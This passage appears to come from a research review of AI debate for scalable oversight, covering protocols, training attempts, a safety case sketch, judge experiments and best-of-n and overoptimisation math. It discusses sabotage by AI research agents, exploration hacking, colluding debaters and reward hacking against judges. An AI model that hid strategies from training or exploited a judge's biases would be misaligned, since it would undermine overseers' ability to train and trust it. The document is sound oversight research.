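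The computation the critic needs grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The guaranteed reward can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest proposer an average payoff of 1/256, while the last round alone can add or subtract as much as 1. Detecting such a small advantage during training would take many debates.

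### Checking a random piece of the argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and marks which are true. The critic may object that the argument is too sensitive, and if it can show this, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the argument's structure. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and a person judges the last one reached.

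Suppose the proposer says that two thirds of the literature supports its claim, when most of it does not. It must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those it listed as support. A critic that picks one of the listed papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that was misdescribed. If the chance of picking a false claim is at least 1 in ρ at each level, the chance of catching the lie over d levels is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 191 times would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. With 99 papers or subclaims at each of the three levels, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 claims.

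Whatever its opponent does, a proposer that is right and argues honestly wins every one of these debates, and a critic that follows the sampling rule catches a wrong answer with at least the stated probability. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria, but they ran no training experiments.

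They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if its only information about human judgment comes from asking people for judgments. Handling more fragile arguments would require a further assumption about how people judge, or a way to use the critic's own knowledge.

Since this critic needs no skill at persuasion, a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single model proves its work to the judge. They think debate's usual assumptions, that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, may be unrealistic. One of their protocols works when errors in a small fraction of the human judgments would not change the result, because the judge can then spot-check those judgments. Unlike Li and colleagues' protocol, it requires everyone to fix the full calculation in advance.

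### Whether training can find the winning strategy

These proofs all establish that a good strategy exists, but a model still has to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance what the judge will accept. The debaters see a series of questions and learn only the verdict on each debate, not the true answer.

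In some of the cases Lechner and colleagues constructed, adversarial debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation helps because the pair can choose the arguments whose verdicts they will learn the most from. These cases show that a strong incentive to win doesn't always lead debaters to the truth fastest. They don't show that cooperation would work better with language models, which start with extensive knowledge of human judgment and might collude.

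Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues found problems on which a learner makes only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels, the error rate eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. The d × k result is a worst case, and real judges' errors may be more or less harmful depending on whether training can exploit them.

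In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They started with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave them questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote.

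Guan and Hou updated the critic at every iteration, for up to 100 iterations, to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (0 or 1). They updated the proposer every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning. This schedule followed the advice to train the critic more often, but they departed from the theory by training the critic on truth labels for subclaims instead of the negative of the proposer's reward.

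Neither model learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. The proposer's outputs barely differed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear improvement. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

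Guan and Hou connected the failure to four assumptions in the theory:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The critic gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its Brier score fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| The proposer breaks claims down in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each player learns a good response to the other | The proposer hardly changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
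| The final judgments are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but the experiment is too small to establish that. The main run updated the proposer once every five iterations, at most 20 times in total, so it is unsurprising that the proposer barely changed. It also kept losing reward, so it did not learn much about exploiting the critic's weaknesses, despite the abstract's claim that the models learned to do this. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and poor subclaims as limitations. Their results are better evidence that these models could not yet play the game than that playing it well leads to wrong answers.

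A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to rule out this kind of failure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what that would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work. The developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at the debate game and that good play means the agent is mostly honest. The developer would also have to show that the agent stays honest in use, for which the sketch relies on continued training, and that the agent's remaining errors could not add up to a disaster.

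Debaters are good at the game when training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A plateau in reward is weak evidence of this, because training may have settled on strategies that only beat similar ones. Buhl and colleagues also require people to judge the final subclaims without large systematic errors. Random errors should cancel out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias, as experiments with model judges have shown.

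The obstacle to good play that most worries Buhl and colleagues is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never try a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The developer therefore needs what they call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models have not passed up large rewards. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One method they suggest is best-of-n sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could find. This estimate would be only a minimum, since longer training might find strategies that sampling misses.

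## When a critic helps a weaker judge

Models not trained to debate are far from optimal play, but if they debate questions with known answers, the judge's verdicts still show a developer what reward the debaters would get at the start of training. A judge that does well at this stage may fail later, once optimisation has made the debaters more persuasive.

### When only the debaters can read the text

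The early successes came from experiments that hid information from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, read the story and defended opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their speeches, with labels showing which quotations really came from the story. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

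| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

(These debates were already lightly optimised, because Khan and colleagues kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each speech.)

The AI judge was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. When it could read the story, it scored 92.5%. Much of the benefit of debate could therefore have come from finding the right passage. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024 on three reading tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with no article, but all of them did best when they read the article. These experiments are a poor model of a supervisor who has the whole document and still can't tell whether the answer is right.

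Kenton and colleagues therefore added questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, a weak baseline in these experiments, but had mixed results against the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to weigh arguments.

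The case for debate was clearer when the model chose its own answer. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as well when it had chosen a wrong answer as when it had chosen a right one. With an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. This comparison is closer to training, where the proposer writes its own answers and the developer doesn't know which are wrong.

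### Five pairs of models

Two years later, Elasky and colleagues made a similar comparison with much stronger models. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid without error. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and the consultant defended an answer it had written itself.

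Accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything, because most of the proposers' answers were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For wrong answers, a hit is one that the judge rejects, a miss is one that it accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is also 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

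| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
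| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair and the original instructions, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. It accepted about 95% of correct programs in both cases. If an accepted program earned a reward of 1 and a rejected one earned 0, a correct program would earn on average 0.34 more than a wrong one under consultancy and 0.62 more under debate. Training depends on this difference in reward, and the critic nearly doubled it.

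A one-sided defence can be worse than none because it makes wrong answers easier to believe as well as right ones. When the Claude judge read only the answer, it was too suspicious, and 21.0% of its verdicts rejected a correct grid. Adding the consultant's explanation cut this to 2.5% but raised the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong grid from 16.0% to 27.7%. With a critic present, the two error rates fell to 0.8% and 18.5%.

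More text alone didn't produce these gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant with its own answer to the programming problems, the score didn't change significantly for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. Later speeches added nothing measurable. For the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict from the critic's opening alone as from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Stopping after the opening cut the cost of a debate between the larger Qwen models from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents, not counting the proposer's answer. These results are for untrained models, and rebuttals could still change what debaters learn to say.

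All these figures depend on the answer key being right. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests when it saw a debate, but only 30% when it read the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates from 1 to 10 January, inclusive, but the test passed only programs that returned nine dates. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the benchmark recorded an error by the judge. A review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

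### What the judge has to gain, and whether it checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs by two necessary conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is without the critique. The judge must also check whether the critic's objection is correct, rather than simply accept and summarise it.

They measured the critic's advantage over the judge by scoring its decisions to agree or disagree with the proposer in the same way as the judge's verdicts. In the three pairs that gained, the critic scored well above the judge. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic only 0.7 points above. The more familiar comparison, between how well a debater checks answers and how well it produces them, did not separate the pairs that gained from the rest. Every debater was better at checking, with accuracy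 of 76% to 91% against solve rates of 60% to 74%. Being better at checking than solving does not make a critic useful to a judge that can check just as well.

Results with a stronger judge support this explanation. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B, instead of its smaller relative, judge the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The judge's score under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score under debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, or to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. The stronger judge could already find most of the errors the critic would have pointed out.

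One programming problem asked for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program treated any total of n or more as possible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge in the larger Qwen pair read only the proposer's answer, it worked through the examples in the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new three-node case, traced the program on it and found the error.

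The gpt-oss judge received an equally good critique of another program, which printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct answer was 1. The critic named that input, but the judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues measured how common each behaviour was by having Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The judges that gained from debate had checked in 88% to 100% of cases under consultancy and 91% to 100% under debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These weaker judges seem to have checked less under debate because they could defer to an opponent. No person verified Opus's labels, so the sharp drop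 for gpt-oss is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment didn't test a good critic with a credulous judge or a poor critic with a careful one. The two null results also don't rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. On mathematics problems added later, gpt-oss scored a higher macro-F1 with debate (0.746) than with consultancy (0.682). But its judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone, so the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's advocacy.

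On the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The judge is useful only when the critic might mislead it, and these experiments gave the critic little incentive to do so.

### Whether a helpful critic makes a debate

Julian Michael, an author of earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic seemed more like an aid to grading than an adversary if it could agree with the proposer and reasoned openly about which side to take. Michael thought research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

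The team accepted that its format was not adversarial, and said it had chosen the format for a fair comparison with consultancy. It planned to train models on both this cooperative game and a zero-sum one. In the reward it suggested for the cooperative game, one model gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses if it is right.

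This reward would reduce the incentive to invent flaws. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. A critic facing a correct answer gets 0 by agreeing, so a false objection has a higher expected reward only if it persuades the judge more than half the time. In a constant-sum game, a false objection raises the critic's reward whenever it wins even one extra vote. Under the proposed reward, two models also couldn't earn a positive score by endorsing each other's wrong answers, although they would still avoid a loss if the judge missed the errors. Nobody has yet reported whether training on this reward works.

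Michael's objection limits what we can conclude about training from the results. The untrained critics disputed a correct answer in only 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. A critic that earns reward by defeating the proposer will dispute correct answers much more often. The gains are therefore probably closer to an upper estimate of how well these judges would do against a hostile critic.

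Michael also questioned macro-F1, which can favour a judge that splits its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The team recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones and always gives guessing a score of 50%. Debate still gained 13.1 to 14.3 points on the three successful pairs, so the choice of score does not explain the result.

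### People and AI models as judges

Training on human verdicts would be slow and expensive, so recent experiments use AI models as judges. A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested whether human and AI judges respond to debate in the same way. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, such as supersonic flight, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. Each participant chose a statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, with 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

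Before the debate, 54 of the 92 people were wrong and 38 were right. The debate changed the minds of 19 of those who were wrong (35%) and 4 of those who were right (11%). If people had just been guessing again, both groups would have switched at about the same rate, so the arguments seem to have moved people towards the right answer. After consultancy, which uses a single advocate, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 compared with 58 to 68.

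Even with this improvement, the debate group gave 53 correct answers out of 92 (57.6%), which is not clearly better than chance. The false statements were meant to sound plausible. People who began with a false belief about the wider subject were right only 44% of the time after the debate.

By contrast, most of the AI judges probably knew the facts already, so Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which the instructions gave the judge a general belief about the subject. This belief was true in half the cases and false in the other half. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

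| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% to 57.6%* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% to 90.4%* | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.9% | 53.8% to 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 79.0% | 52.3% to 50.8% |

Small open models did worse. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates, which is slightly below guessing.

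When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if it was false. This may not show how the model handles a belief it actually holds. The model was instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory.

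People gained more from debate than most of the AI judges did, but without an assigned belief, the five models in the table still finished between 79% and 96%, far above the human result, and had less to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the large gains on hidden stories. More tentatively, they suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are consistent with this.

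A developer who replaces human judges with an AI therefore can't assume that gains measured with people will carry over. A high score on familiar facts isn't enough either. The AI judge has to improve on questions it gets wrong by itself, because those resemble the work that debate is meant to supervise.

Adding more copies of the same judge may not help much. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people in groups of three, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8%, not a significant change, and groups of seven did no better. The eight votes per debate in the 2026 training runs also come from a single model, so they share its consistent mistakes. But panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing the debate among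 themselves. Carro and colleagues had also given those judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

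## Best-of-n applied to one speech at a time

In most of these experiments, the judge read the debater's first draft of each speech, but in Khan and colleagues' debates the judge read only the best of 16 drafts. This method, best-of-n with n = 16, is the simplest way to find out how debates change when the debaters get better at winning.

### How selection changes a model's behaviour

Best-of-n amounts to a new policy, because it changes the probability of each output. Suppose a developer has a pool of N outputs and ranks them by score from 1 (worst) to N (best). Best-of-n draws n outputs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the highest-ranked. The probability that it chooses the output of rank r is

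(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, in which case output r never came up. With four outputs and two draws, the probabilities of selecting each output, from worst to best, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, compared with 1/4 each without selection.

Arcadia Alignment uses this formula to avoid repeated sampling. A developer can score one pool and then calculate the results for any n. In a pool of 50, best-of-10 picks one of the top five outputs 65% of the time, and best-of-20 does so 88% of the time.

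To see how this affects accuracy, suppose only one of four outputs is correct and it has the second-highest score. The top-scoring output is wrong but fools the judge.

| n | Chance of choosing the correct output | Chance of choosing the output that fools the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 58% |
| 5 | 21% | 76% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% |

Light selection helps because it mostly discards the two worst outputs, but heavier selection does harm because it increasingly picks the one output that the judge overrates. The average score keeps rising as selection gets heavier.

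### How far selection moves the model

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original model. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n,

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

This limit is about 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 2.05 at n = 20. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

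*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n attempts, which is usually true of a hundred-word speech but may not be true of a one-word answer.

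Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-n output scores higher than a fresh sample from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 91% for n = 10 and 95% for n = 20, so most of the possible improvement over a single sample comes at small n.

The formula for best-of-n also implies that selection can make any output, or any kind of output, at most n times as likely. If a model uses some trick in one answer out of 100,000, best-of-16 will use it in at most 16 out of 100,000, even if the judge always prefers it.

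### The policy that reinforcement learning aims for

Reinforcement learning can also include a limit on how far the model moves. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the training algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

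The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If β is 0.2 and one output scores 0.2 more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

This reweighting depends on how much the scores differ, while best-of-n depends only on their ranking. The table compares the two methods for four outputs that start out equally likely, using two invented sets of scores.

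| Rank | Best-of-2, either set of scores | Reweighting, scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | Reweighting, scores 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 6% | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| 4 (best) | 44% | 64% | 29% |

When the judge gives the outputs nearly equal scores, reweighting leaves the model almost unchanged. Best-of-n still selects as strongly as it would if the scores were far apart, even if the small differences are only noise.

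Best-of-n and KL-penalized training can still produce very similar policies when there are many possible outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the two methods become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In simulations with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies stayed at or below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. This supports using best-of-n as a lower-compute substitute for training, but the comparison is with the ideal policy for a fixed reward. A real training run may not reach that policy, or may use no KL penalty.

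### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The standard experiment on too much optimisation predates the current debate work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer could optimise against an imperfect reward before the real quality of the answers fell. Measuring real quality with people would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, define it. They then used its preferences between pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

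They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each method and proxy, and this β is unrelated to the one in the reweighting formula. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 10, for example, the gain would fall to zero by about n = 740. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

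Random errors in the proxy don't fully explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in score is then real, so quality keeps rising with the score. A fall requires something else, such as the highest scores going to outputs that exploit a particular weakness of the proxy. A debate judge can fail in the same way.

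Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score. They therefore advised against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. A best-of-20 experiment at 2.05 nats does not correspond to a training run that has moved 2.05 nats.

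Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though this result might depend on the training settings.

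*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation in methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, and correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

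√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, drawing 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. With noise-free preferences, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, both for best-of-n and for the exponential reweighting above. But they applied the reweighting to answers already sampled from the original model and left training for future work, so the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that a trained model would behave the same way.

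A debate judge is usually a general-purpose model given instructions, so there is no obvious M to put in the formula. A similar limit probably still applies, because optimisation can improve answers only as far as the judge can tell good ones from bad. A critic that supplies missing information could raise that limit.

Developers can also weaken the selection pressure with soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n samples at random but favours those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this method, which gives finer control over the pressure than changing n. Developers can also combine several reward models, which makes it harder for an output to succeed by exploiting errors in one of them. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier experiments showed that combining models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

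### Choosing a speech before the reply

Selecting a speech is harder in a debate because its value depends on what the opponent says next. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters spoke simultaneously, so there was no opposing speech from that round to judge a draft against. The researchers used the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong" in its place.

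For each speech, the procedure was as follows.

1. The debater writes 16 drafts with its private reasoning hidden, and a program checks the quotations in each against the story.
2. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo reads the debate so far, one draft and the placeholder. Like the judge, it can't see the story.
3. It names the answer it prefers, A or B, in a single word. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the debater's side.
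4. The draft with the highest score enters the debate, and the other 15 are discarded.

Both debaters used best-of-n selection in each of three rounds. The same model scored the candidate speeches and later judged the debate, so the procedure optimised directly for that judge's approval, without using the answer key.

In one published example, the two drafts had log probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.3%. Both looked like near-certain winners because the placeholder is such a weak opponent. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so this small difference decided between them, although it may be weak evidence of which draft would do better against a real opponent.

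Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A separate adviser model with access to the story wrote several criticisms of a draft speech, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised the speech. Debaters were more persuasive with this method than with no optimisation, but less persuasive than with best-of-n. Revision also made debaters on the wrong side more likely to concede, because some criticisms called for evidence that did not exist.

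Best-of-n can exploit a judge's biases as well as find better arguments. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer speeches even when they were worse, so best-of-n could have improved the win rate just by choosing the longest draft. Khan and colleagues prevented this by discarding drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every draft they needed, so that enough would pass.

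### Whether more persuasive debaters help the judge

Two copies of the same debater each win half their debates against each other on average, however persuasive the debater is, so Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by having different debaters compete. They created 20 debaters from four language models, using various amounts of best-of-n and critique-and-refinement, and ran a tournament on 291 questions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides so that neither benefited from having the easier answer.

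They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 100-point lead in rating means winning about 64% of debates. Claude 2.1 without optimisation had a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across three AI judges, so it should beat Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates.

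Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of each debater debated 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. The trend held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although neither had helped choose the speeches.

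With lone consultants, the judge's accuracy instead fell as n increased, and consultants with the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than those with the right answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. This contrast with debate is stronger evidence for debate than the difference in accuracy at any single n, because the same kind of optimisation made the judge more accurate when there was an opponent and less accurate when there wasn't.

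It is less clear how much of the improvement in debate came from best-of-n. The choice of language model predicted a debater's rating better than anything else, so the trend across 20 debaters partly reflects differences between strong and weak models. GPT-4-Turbo's gains also stopped after n = 16. Khan and colleagues had raised the sampling temperature for n = 32 and suspected that this made the drafts too varied.

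Accuracy was lower, and improved less clearly with the debaters' ratings, when a different model, GPT-4-Base (the version of GPT-4 without later training), chose the speeches for a GPT-4-Turbo judge. A developer who optimises debaters for one judge and then uses another may lose some of the benefit of optimising them.

Khan and colleagues found the same overall pattern with human judges. People judged less accurately when the debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2.1 instead of GPT-4-Turbo. But when people could not ask questions, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across successive experiments with GPT-4 models, from a pilot with no selection to the final version with best-of-16. This is not a controlled comparison, because the questions, instructions and models also changed between experiments. It suggests, however, that people gained less from the selection of speeches than from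 more capable debaters.

Better selection could still have helped in some cases. In two thirds of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the debater did not use a passage in the story that would have settled the question. Best-of-n can't correct this if none of the 16 drafts contains the passage.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that more capable debaters improved the judge's accuracy on a range of tasks, but less than in the earlier study, and that best-of-n made little difference.

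The selection method may partly explain this. According to Arcadia Alignment, Kenton and colleagues asked a language model to pick the most persuasive speech directly, instead of measuring how each draft changed the judge's probabilities. A model's opinion about what is persuasive may not match what persuades a particular judge, especially a weaker one. The poor results with GPT-4-Base in the earlier study also suggest this. But the tasks differed too, and nobody has compared the two selection methods on the same debates.

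### Why the best-looking speech can lose

Both methods are greedy, meaning they make the choice that looks best now without considering what follows. In a debate about who stole a diamond from a ship, for example, one debater might defend the captain. One draft says the captain never left the bridge. Another admits that the captain left once, but points out that this was before the diamond arrived. The invented scores below are the judge's probability of siding with the debater.

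| Draft | Score against the placeholder | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| "The captain never left the bridge" | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| "The captain left once, before the diamond arrived" | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Greedy selection picks the first draft, and the opponent then quotes the passage in which the captain leaves. The second draft scores slightly lower because it admits an awkward fact, but it gives the opponent less to attack. A larger n can make greedy selection worse, since the debater has more chances to produce a bold claim that nobody has yet challenged.

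Khan and colleagues' debaters had some protection against this. After the first round, the selecting model received the opponent's earlier speeches, so a draft that ignored a damaging quotation might score badly. But the model never received the opponent's reply from the current round, even in the last round.

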